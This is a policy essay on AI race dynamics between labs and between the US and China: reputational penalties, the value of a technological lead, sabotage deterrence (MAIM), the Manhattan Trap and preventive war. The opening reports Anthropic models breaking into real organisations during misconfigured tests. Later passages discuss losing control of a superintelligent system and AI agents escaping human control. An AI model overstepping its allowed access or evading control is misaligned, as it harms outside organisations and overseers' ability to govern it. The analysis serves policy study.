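Anthropic had similar accidents on a smaller scale. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests set up incorrectly, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. It also halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its four incidents can't be fairly compared with OpenAI's 80 or more, because the companies may not have searched equally hard or counted the same things.

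Anthropic disclosed the incidents in its IPO filing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), but investors still bought its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports, and the shares ended their first day 17% higher, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to customers preferring OpenAI's models to some of Anthropic's.

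On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz doubts that the company will slow down on its own. In his reading, Anthropic commits in its filing to admitting outside evaluators, but treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together.

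### Evidence on reputational penalties

Economists usually measure the cost of an accident with an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price around the news with the change in the rest of the market. This wasn't possible for OpenAI or Anthropic during the incidents, because neither had publicly traded shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) contains an event study of model releases. In the five days after a release by a leading developer, the shares that tend to rise most with AI gained 1.7% more than those that tend to rise least. Adjusting for other influences on share prices reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. Investors thus seem to reward progress, but the study didn't cover accidents, so it isn't evidence of whether investors punish them.

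Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that car and drug recalls cost the makers' shareholders much more than the direct expense of the recalls, and that competitors' shareholders lost money too. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls, corrected some of the data and found little sign of significant losses.

*The liability of good reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) studied American car recalls from 1975 to 1999 and found that highly regarded carmakers suffered a larger market penalty. Buyers may have been more disappointed because they expected better from these carmakers. The paper also tested the opposite idea, that a good reputation softens the penalty because buyers who trust a carmaker treat the defect as an exception. The effect of reputation also depended on how easily buyers could find a substitute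 and on whether the carmaker specialised in one part of the market.

If the same is true of AI, Anthropic has more to lose from a serious accident than a rival that has talked less about safety, and would also have more reason to prevent one. Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, found that carmakers with strong or weak reputations were better at reducing defects than those with middling ones. He argues that a strong or weak reputation gave carmakers more motive to learn from their mistakes.

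Customers may also judge a product separately from its maker. *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls* (Majid and Rhee, 2018) found that a product's reputation and its maker's can have opposite effects in a recall. Someone could think worse of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach and still like ChatGPT as much as before.

How much an accident damages a company's reputation also depends on who is hurt. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, with little sign of further loss from damaged reputation. People who live near a polluting factory often aren't its customers, so they can't punish it by buying elsewhere. OpenAI's known incidents also mainly affected outsiders.

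So far there is better evidence that customers barely react to accidents than that reputation disciplines AI developers. Even Cruise's passengers kept using it until California took its cars off the road. OpenAI stopped training twice and gave up a major release, apparently without any regulator ordering it to, which could suggest that it was protecting its reputation. But it may have been more worried about regulators, or about the models themselves, than about losing customers.

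Businesses might react differently if an agent leaked their own records. OpenAI and Anthropic get so much of their business revenue from their largest customers that an accident would be very expensive if it drove away even a few of them.

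## What a technological lead gives a state

A government can put up with losses and unhappy customers at its AI companies if their technology makes the country more powerful than rival countries. The power a lead brings depends on what the country can do with it before its rivals catch up.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The strongest claim is that a lead in AI could give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate all the others. Bostrom, who introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), thought the holder might use it to set up a "singleton", a world order in which a single agency makes the most important decisions.

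*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements from people who expect something similar. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough, and that the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, warns that bids for dominance could be destabilising, but also says AI could transform economic and military power.

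To gain a decisive advantage from AI, a state needs AI far more capable than its rivals' and has to turn that capability into weapons or wealth before they catch up. A larger jump in capability could make both the conversion and staying ahead easier, by speeding up weapons research and leaving rivals with more ground to cover.

Suppose a country is seven months ahead in AI and needs three years to design and build a new generation of weapons. Its rivals will have equally good AI for the last 29 months of that period. If the weapon is instead software for breaking into a rival's networks, the country might be able to use it within days. A short lead is therefore most useful when the country doesn't have to build anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that current cybersecurity can't stop a determined state from stealing a model, which could end the lead early.

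*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 400 (0.99⁶⁰⁰). To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.98% chance of destroying each one.

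This calculation assumes that each warhead's survival is independent, which isn't realistic when several share a submarine or a storage site. The attacker might also disable the command system instead of the warheads, or shoot down whatever survived. But it couldn't rehearse the whole attack, and it might lose several cities if it made a single mistake.

### What the nuclear monopoly bought

The United States probably came closest to a decisive strategic advantage when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates this monopoly from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. The United States had made an enormous technological jump but struggled to turn it into usable military power.

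| Year | American nuclear warheads | Total yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

These figures come from *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the political scientist Paul Avey's study of how the US atomic monopoly affected Soviet behaviour. Until mid-1948, the United States had only 30 to 35 bombers that could carry atomic bombs, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. By mid-1948, all the crews together could prepare two a day, so preparing 50 would have taken 25 days. In a simulated attack later that year, half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from their targets, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy them.

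The Soviet Union had an estimated 175 divisions, and American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in about six months. They expected to retreat at first, then bomb the Soviet Union slowly while the United States mobilised a much larger army. They didn't think nuclear weapons alone would win the war.

Even so, the monopoly seems to have made Stalin more careful. He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, pulled his troops out of Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for control of the straits. Avey attributes this caution partly to fear of American bombs. The Soviet Union had other reasons to avoid a war, since it was still recovering from the last one and had a much smaller economy.

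The American monopoly on nuclear weapons didn't prevent the Berlin blockade. In June 1948, the Soviet Union cut the land and water routes between Berlin and the western zones of Germany, hoping to stop the United States, Britain and France from creating a West German state. The three countries supplied their parts of the city by air. Soviet forces could have made the airlift far harder by jamming radar, but they left it mostly alone and kept working with Western officials at the centre that managed air traffic. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of the new state.

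Avey argues that the American nuclear monopoly helped keep the Berlin crisis from becoming a war. He admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin, so he relies on their general fear of American bombs and on how they behaved. If he is right, the monopoly limited how far the Soviet Union would go but couldn't make it give up something it considered vital. The monopoly also didn't get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe.

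The American lead also gave Stalin a reason to catch up, and as soon as the war ended he ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. According to Asterisk, the Soviet test surprised even people who had predicted its date fairly well. The United States then took the lead again by testing a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, but the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

A state may also decide not to use its whole advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes Bostrom's argument that people are reluctant to bet everything they have on a 50–50 chance of doubling it. He thinks an AI might not share this reluctance, so the American restraint of the 1940s is weak evidence of what a superintelligent system would do with the same advantage.

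A country could probably use an AI lead more quickly than the United States could use its early monopoly on nuclear weapons. A developer can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it has, and the model can help with research into its successor. A country can also benefit from AI every day without threatening anyone. However, the United States faced no risk of nuclear retaliation until 1949, and a country that leads in AI today has rivals with nuclear weapons. The American government also kept the size of its arsenal secret, while AI companies sell access to their models to the public.

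### Dreadnought and the value of an old lead

A breakthrough can also damage the country that makes it. In 1906, Britain, which already had the world's strongest navy, introduced HMS Dreadnought. The ship had ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster. British critics complained that it made the rest of their own fleet obsolete.

Suppose Britain had 40 older battleships and Germany had 20. If one dreadnought was worth four of the older ships, Britain's lead fell from 20 up-to-date ships to the equivalent of five. To get back to 20, it had to build 15 more dreadnoughts than Germany. More generally, if an old ship is worth a fraction *v* of a new one, and *B* and *G* are the numbers of new ships on each side:

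- Britain's lead = *v*(40 − 20) + (*B* − *G*)

Germany's first dreadnought entered service in 1909, less than three years after Britain's. Britain stayed ahead by building more of them, and in 1916 it sent 28 dreadnought battleships to the Battle of Jutland against Germany's 16. Britain's shipyards and money mattered more to that lead than building the first dreadnought did.

Britain couldn't have preserved its old fleet's value for long by waiting. Robert Farley points out in The Diplomat (2019) that the Dreadnought combined existing technologies, and that Japan and the United States had the idea first but built more slowly. Britain might have preferred a world in which nobody built such ships, but if someone was going to, it was better off building them first. In the terms used earlier, the prize gap was positive even if the net benefit of winning was negative.

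The analogy between the Dreadnought and AI is weaker than it looks. The Dreadnought made a country's older battleships obsolete, but a country that adopts a new training method can still use its existing data centres and chips to train the next model. The new method does make older models less useful, but developers replace those within months anyway, while navies expected to use a battleship for many years.

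A closer parallel would be a method that needed so little computing power that extra chips hardly mattered. Investors briefly feared something like this in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and said it had been cheap to train. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Its shares later recovered as developers found uses for more computing power, so better methods have not yet made a large stock of chips worthless.

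### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Nuclear bombs and battleships did little for the rest of the economy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks AI has more in common with electricity, a general-purpose technology that many industries can use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that got ahead economically were those that spread such technologies most effectively through their economies, even if they didn't invent them first or dominate the most glamorous new industries.

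| Period | Country that came out ahead | What it spread widely | Strengths of its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain | Iron machinery | France had excellent scientists and elite engineers |
| Second Industrial Revolution | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | Germany led in chemicals |
| Information revolution, late 20th century | United States | Computers | Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips |

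Ding argues that spreading a technology takes many people with ordinary engineering skills. Britain had many mechanics who could install and repair machines, while France trained excellent engineers at its elite schools. American universities later produced plenty of mechanical engineers and then software engineers. Japan is an especially useful case because many people in the 1980s expected its success in electronics to make it the world's leading economy.

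Three cases can't rule out other explanations. The United States also had a huge domestic market, and Japan's property and stock market crash would have hurt its economy however it used computers. Ding doesn't claim to explain everything about the rise of great powers. He told the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he was asking a narrower question about Britain: if technology drove its rise, how did it make the British economy more productive?

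A country with a worse AI model could still gain more than the leader by using AI in more of its economy. Suppose the leader's AI raises output by 30% wherever people use it, but they use it in only 20% of the economy. Total output rises by 6%. The follower's older AI raises output by only 25%, but people use it in 40% of the economy, so total output rises by 10%.

The biggest objection to applying Ding's theory to AI is that AI might spread much faster than earlier technologies. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) showed that American factories took about four decades after the first power stations opened to get half of their mechanical power from electric motors. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit. A capable AI agent could do some of the work of reorganizing a business to use AI. And if superintelligence quickly gave one country a decisive weapon,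 it wouldn't matter how many of its businesses had adopted AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think, based on earlier general-purpose technologies, that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength mostly depends on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. A country with better AI but few factories might be at a disadvantage against one that can make millions of drones.

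### Copying weapons and learning to use them

Some technologies are hard for followers to copy. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate as they have grown more complex. They contrast Germany, which quickly matched the Dreadnought battleship, with China, which has struggled for years to match the American F-22 stealth fighter.

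In an interview with Gady (2019), Andrea Gilli explained that much of the knowledge needed to make such weapons is tacit, meaning people learned it from experience and haven't written it down. Many engineers and workers each hold part of it, so stealing the blueprints isn't enough. Mauro Gilli said tiny mistakes can ruin an aircraft, such as impurities in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of the wrong width. He said China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

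Farley objects that the Dreadnought may have been easier to copy because it recombined existing parts. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli reply that several of those parts were themselves new, and that the F-22 also built on earlier aircraft. They accept that some kinds of innovation are harder to copy than others, but think the growth in complexity since 1900 matters more.

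China has made progress since then. It now puts its own engines in its J-20 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2017, about 11 years after the F-22. The Gillis' scepticism about drones also looks weaker now. Mauro Gilli said in 2019 that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded, but Russia and Ukraine have since used drones in enormous numbers. The Gillis may still be right about jet engines, even if cheap, simple weapons spread quickly.

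A finished AI model is easier to copy than a jet engine, because a thief who has the file and enough chips can run it. Training the next model requires more tacit knowledge, and making the chips requires still more, so the Gillis' argument fits chipmaking very well. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype of the machine needed to print the most advanced chips, with help from former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the working machines. The prototype could produce the necessary light but had not yet made a usable chip.

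Once a country has a weapon, its armed forces still have to learn how to use it. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that adopting a military innovation takes money and the organisational capacity to change recruiting, training and operations. Britain, for example, put the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck into service in 1918, but for most of the next two decades its air force controlled the navy's aircraft. By 1941, the United States and Japan were ahead in carrier warfare.

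AI may require similar changes. An army that buys an excellent model gains little if officers have to wait a week for permission to act on its advice. If officers trust the model too readily, it could do more harm than good. The country that develops the best model may therefore not have the armed forces that use it best.

### The United States and China

The United States has far more resources for AI than China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts its computing infrastructure at about ten times China's, and its private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion to China's $9.3 billion. The investment figures exclude Chinese government spending. The paper argues that these advantages haven't produced a lasting gap in capability, partly because better methods get more out of the same computing power.

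Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. Such votes can miss differences on hard tasks. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, compared with the 49 months that the American nuclear monopoly lasted.

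China has more trouble catching up in chips. Because of American export controls, Chinese developers pay far more than others for Nvidia's advanced chips. They can compensate with more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did, but they will also need chips to serve their users and run AI agents. A shortage could slow the spread of AI through China's economy even if its best models stay close to America's.

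Estimates conflict on whether the United States or China uses AI more. Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age Americans used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 16% of working-age people in China. But a Chinese government agency, the China Internet Network Information Center, reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft's estimate may miss many people who use Chinese services, and the Chinese survey may include people who have barely tried AI.

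In August 2025, China's government set a target for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Ding has argued that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. China would still have to train engineers and persuade factory managers to change how they work, but if it came close to the target, it could gain a lot from AI even without the best model.

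Both countries also want AI for their armed forces. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In October, Reuters reported that the Chinese state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model and could drive itself on support missions. Contracts and demonstrations are poor evidence of military strength, because they don't show whether soldiers can rely on the technology in combat.

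On this evidence, the American lead is real but far short of a decisive strategic advantage. It could matter more if AI began improving itself quickly, or if the shortage of chips held China back for years.

### When the state wins and the company doesn't

The United States has kept its lead more reliably than any of its companies has. The top developer in Epoch AI's ranking changed repeatedly in 2025 and early 2026, but every model that held first place was American. OpenAI loses customers when Google or Anthropic overtakes it, but the American government still has access to a leading model.

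Falling prices can also hurt the developer and help the country, because the developer earns less for the same work but far more businesses can afford to use AI. If Ding is right, a government should welcome falling prices even when they make its AI companies less profitable. Switching costs help the supplier but can hurt the country if they keep businesses on worse or more expensive models.

Sales abroad can earn a company money while shrinking its country's lead. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The sales would help Chinese developers catch up. Anthropic, by contrast, stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. One of its executives told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

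A government also may not control the technology that gives it a lead. The American government owned its nuclear weapons, but it has to buy AI from companies that can refuse its terms. In February 2026, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

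Anthropic could afford to lose the contract because it was worth at most $200 million, little more than 1% of what the company took in during the third quarter of 2026. The government could turn to OpenAI, which quickly made its own agreement with the department. But if one company had been years ahead of the rest, the government would have had to accept its terms, force it to cooperate or do without the best model.

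## How rival states respond to a lead

A rival government lacks the home government's power to put pressure on a leading AI company, but it can steal the company's models, sabotage or bomb its data centres, or speed up an AI programme of its own. The more valuable the lead seems, the more reason the rival has to try one of these.

### What the risk of conflict does to the prize

Theft is probably the cheapest response. Soviet spies stole key information from the Manhattan Project while the Soviet Union worked on its own bomb. States have also sabotaged weaker rivals' programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme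 in the early 1960s but didn't do it.

An attack on the leader's project is preventive if a rival uses force now because it expects to be in a worse position later. Suppose the leader's dominance would do the rival 300 units of harm. An attack would do the rival 50 units of harm, including the risk of retaliation, and would have a 60% chance of stopping the project. On average, the attack would prevent 180 units of harm, which is more than 50, so it is worth making. If the leader's dominance would do only 60 units of harm, the attack would prevent 36 on average and would not be worth making.

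The leader has to allow for this when it works out what winning is worth. Write *A* for the value of winning compared with a world without a race, *q* for the chance of conflict before the lead pays off, and *W* for what the conflict would cost the leader. Then:

- expected value of winning = (1 − *q*)*A* − *qW*

If *A* is 100, *W* is 400 and *q* is 10%, winning is worth 90 minus 40, or 50. The leader breaks even when *q* equals *A*/(*A* + *W*), which here is 20%.

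Doubling *A* to 200 would raise the expected value to 140 if nothing else changed. But a bigger prize for the leader usually means a bigger loss for the rival, so *q* is likely to rise. If *q* rises above 25%, the leader is worse off than with the smaller prize.

| With *W* at 400 | Value of winning (*A*) | Chance of conflict (*q*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals steal the technology and nearly keep up | 40 | 2% | 31 |
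| Moderate lead | 100 | 10% | 50 |
| Lead that promises dominance | 200 | 40% | −40 |

These numbers are invented. The formula also assumes that a conflict destroys the whole prize, though a leader that won might keep some of it.

The chance of conflict also depends on what rivals fear, which may differ from what the leader can do. Some analysts worry that AI could find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, allowing an attacker to destroy them and prevent retaliation. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods. Even so, a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might fire too quickly in a crisis. It might also hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet Union's semi-automatic "dead hand" system is a precedent.

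### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions supporters use to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that the race would defeat itself. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence could do.

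If the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are true, China's government would have to treat an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival. It might decide that a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this risk in only three cases, each unlikely or unattractive. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might try to hide the project, but it would need too many chips, too much electricity and too many people to stay secret. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time for safety.

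Better security doesn't solve the problem. If spies can steal the leader's work, rivals keep up and the lead is worth little, as in the first row of the table. If the work is secure, rivals may see force as their only way to stop the project, as in the last row. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

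Besides war, a state that gains a decisive advantage in AI risks losing control of the system. That would be catastrophic, because a system able to defeat every foreign army could probably defeat its owner's too. Losing control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage requires AI to improve faster than rivals can follow, which leaves little time to learn how to control it. Even if the United States kept control of its system and beat China, the few people commanding the system would have the same advantage over their own country as it has over others, and could use it to end American democracy in a coup.

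If AI brings only a moderate advantage, some of these dangers shrink more than others. War becomes much less likely, because rivals can roughly keep up by developing AI themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and add that gradual improvements tend to spread across borders. Developers would have more time to learn how to control their systems, and a failure would do less damage, although developers in a hurry could still test too little. The danger at home probably shrinks least, since a government doesn't need AI that can defeat China to spy on its own citizens. But the case for racing weakens too, because the winner could no longer dominate the countries behind it.

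The two sides may also disagree about how large the advantage is. If the United States has a lead worth only 100 but China fears domination, the chance of conflict could be 40%. The expected value is then minus 100, lower than in any row of the table. Rendall and colleagues think such disagreements are likely because AI is much harder to count than missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise.

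Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face what game theorists call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, then:

- value of holding back = 10*p*
- value of racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, so each side needs only a little confidence that the other will hold back. By contrast, in the earlier example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3, so each side races whatever it expects the other to do. The examples differ in whether a country that wins alone is better off than it would have been without a race.

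Countries could build the necessary confidence through inspections, but an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would be manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that look different from most civilian ones. They admit this could change if developers learned to train such a model with less computing power or across many sites. Their distinction between civilian and dangerous projects also looks weaker in 2026, when the same companies sell office assistants and use their models to speed up AI research.

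### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The threat of sabotage might stop a bid for dominance without a war or a treaty. Hendrycks describes this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who later joined Meta. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either side would have destroyed both. Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to dominate the others with AI because it expects them to disable its project first. The three think the leading powers are already in this position.

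Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of escalation. A rival would start by spying on developers' messages and devices. It could then covertly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

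MAIM works only if data centres remain vulnerable to attack. The paper estimates that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It recommends that states agree not to build them underground, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

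Deterrence fails if a rival doesn't notice the dangerous project in time. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are doing. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most of them. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might one day inspect a site and report only whether it obeyed the rules.

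IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* agrees that American companies probably couldn't hide their progress from Chinese intelligence. But it says influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. They might see exactly what an American laboratory was doing and not feel threatened until it was too late.

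Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. A developer can restore damaged software from backups, so a cyberattack may only delay the work. If each attack delayed the leader by two months, a rival seven months behind would need four attacks to get ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They think either country might take that risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

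*Superintelligence Strategy* responds to such doubts by noting that there are many ways to attack a project. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so developers may not recognise sabotage. However, sabotage that looks like bad luck doesn't warn anyone to stop. The paper therefore proposes that each side make its readiness to sabotage well known, even if it hides individual attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if developers get much better at stopping hackers and other saboteurs, missiles will be the only threat left, and the standoff will become dangerously unstable.

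Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most worried about AI that takes over AI research completely, but they don't give a threshold at which sabotage would be justified. They call setting one a "wicked problem", meaning it has no clean technical solution. They do want states to spell out the steps of escalation and to leave everyday AI services alone.

A rival state planning to intervene would find it hard to set a threshold for acting. According to Anthropic's automation index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026. The rival could act at that level, which would mean attacking a company that mostly sells software, or wait for 50% or 90% and risk acting too late.

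*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* praises MAIM for starting a necessary debate but rejects threats of preventive war, and instead proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. These measures would avoid the problem of a red line, but they offer less protection against a state that has decided to seek dominance.

### The case for taking the lead anyway

People who want the United States to race compare winning with a world in which the United States holds back and China doesn't, rather than with a peaceful world in which nobody tries to win. If holding back brings a 20% chance of Chinese dominance, and that outcome is worth minus 400 to the United States, holding back is worth minus 80. Racing for dominance was worth minus 40 in the table, so it is the less bad choice.

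Katzke and Futerman give a similar example, although they oppose racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A US government that cared only about national survival, and considered Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, would build it.

Supporters of racing also doubt that an agreement would hold. *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes an American bid for dominance but shares this doubt about voluntary pauses. Armed forces want the abilities that are meant to trigger a pause, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. If someone is going to dominate, supporters would prefer a democracy. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that Dario Amodei called in 2024 for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military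 superiority".

A clear lead might prevent a war. Two countries are more likely to fight if both think they can win, and they can't both think so when one is obviously far ahead. The American nuclear monopoly seems to have made Stalin more cautious. A country that is years ahead could also slow down and test its AI systems properly without losing its lead.

Reaching AGI quickly could also have advantages. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays on whether the ambiguous years before AGI are more dangerous than the race itself. If they are, faster progress would shorten the dangerous period. Once developed, AGI might help governments monitor arms agreements and avoid misjudging each other, a possibility that Rendall and colleagues also mention.

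The argument about deterrence works best for a lead that a country already has. While the country is still building that lead, its rivals have months or years in which they can see what is coming and still have the means to stop it. The 20% chance of Chinese dominance also depends on what the United States does. If China isn't yet set on racing to superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues think, an American dash for it could change China's mind. If restraint and some inspections reduced the chance to 5%, holding back would carry an expected loss of only 20 and would be better than racing.

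### How likely a preventive war is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, considered three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but thought it more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

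A clear lead may not keep the peace. The follower may be too weak to attack, but the leader would have something valuable to protect and might attack before the follower caught up. The term *q* in the leader's payoff therefore has to include wars that the leader starts.

A later RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, names four factors that matter most, which Clark (2025) describes in *Import AI 430* as the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, the losses the attacker would suffer, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond to the 300, the 60% and the 50 in the earlier example. The fourth can make an attack more appealing, since a government that expects a war in any case may prefer to fight while it is the stronger side.

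According to the RAND paper, the risk of an attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as Ding's history of earlier technologies would suggest. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because convincing a president that AGI will change everything may make an attack more likely.

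*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an Argentine defence university's repost of a RAND summary, says that doubts about AGI could strengthen the pressure on leaders to act or discourage them from taking a great risk against an unclear danger. The reasoning is careful, but no such case has ever occurred, so calling the probability of war "low" is a judgement rather than a measured frequency. Even a low probability matters because a war would do so much harm. With *A* at 100 and *W* at 10,000, a 1% chance of war would make winning worth about minus 1.

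The RAND paper recommends spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spares, so that an attack is less likely to work. That contradicts MAIM, which relies on data centres being easy to disable. RAND's advice should reduce the temptation to attack, but it would also help a state seeking dominance to finish its project. The better choice depends on whether an attack or an unstoppable project is the greater danger. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour resilience. They advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, whoever is ahead.

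A rival could attack the supply of chips instead of the data centres. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have been talking about AI risks while competing over chips. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

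Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said US-China AI talks could cover AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Either would harm both governments, so they can cooperate on prevention without giving up their positions in the race. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that in November Bessent added that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but should have no illusions about their differences.

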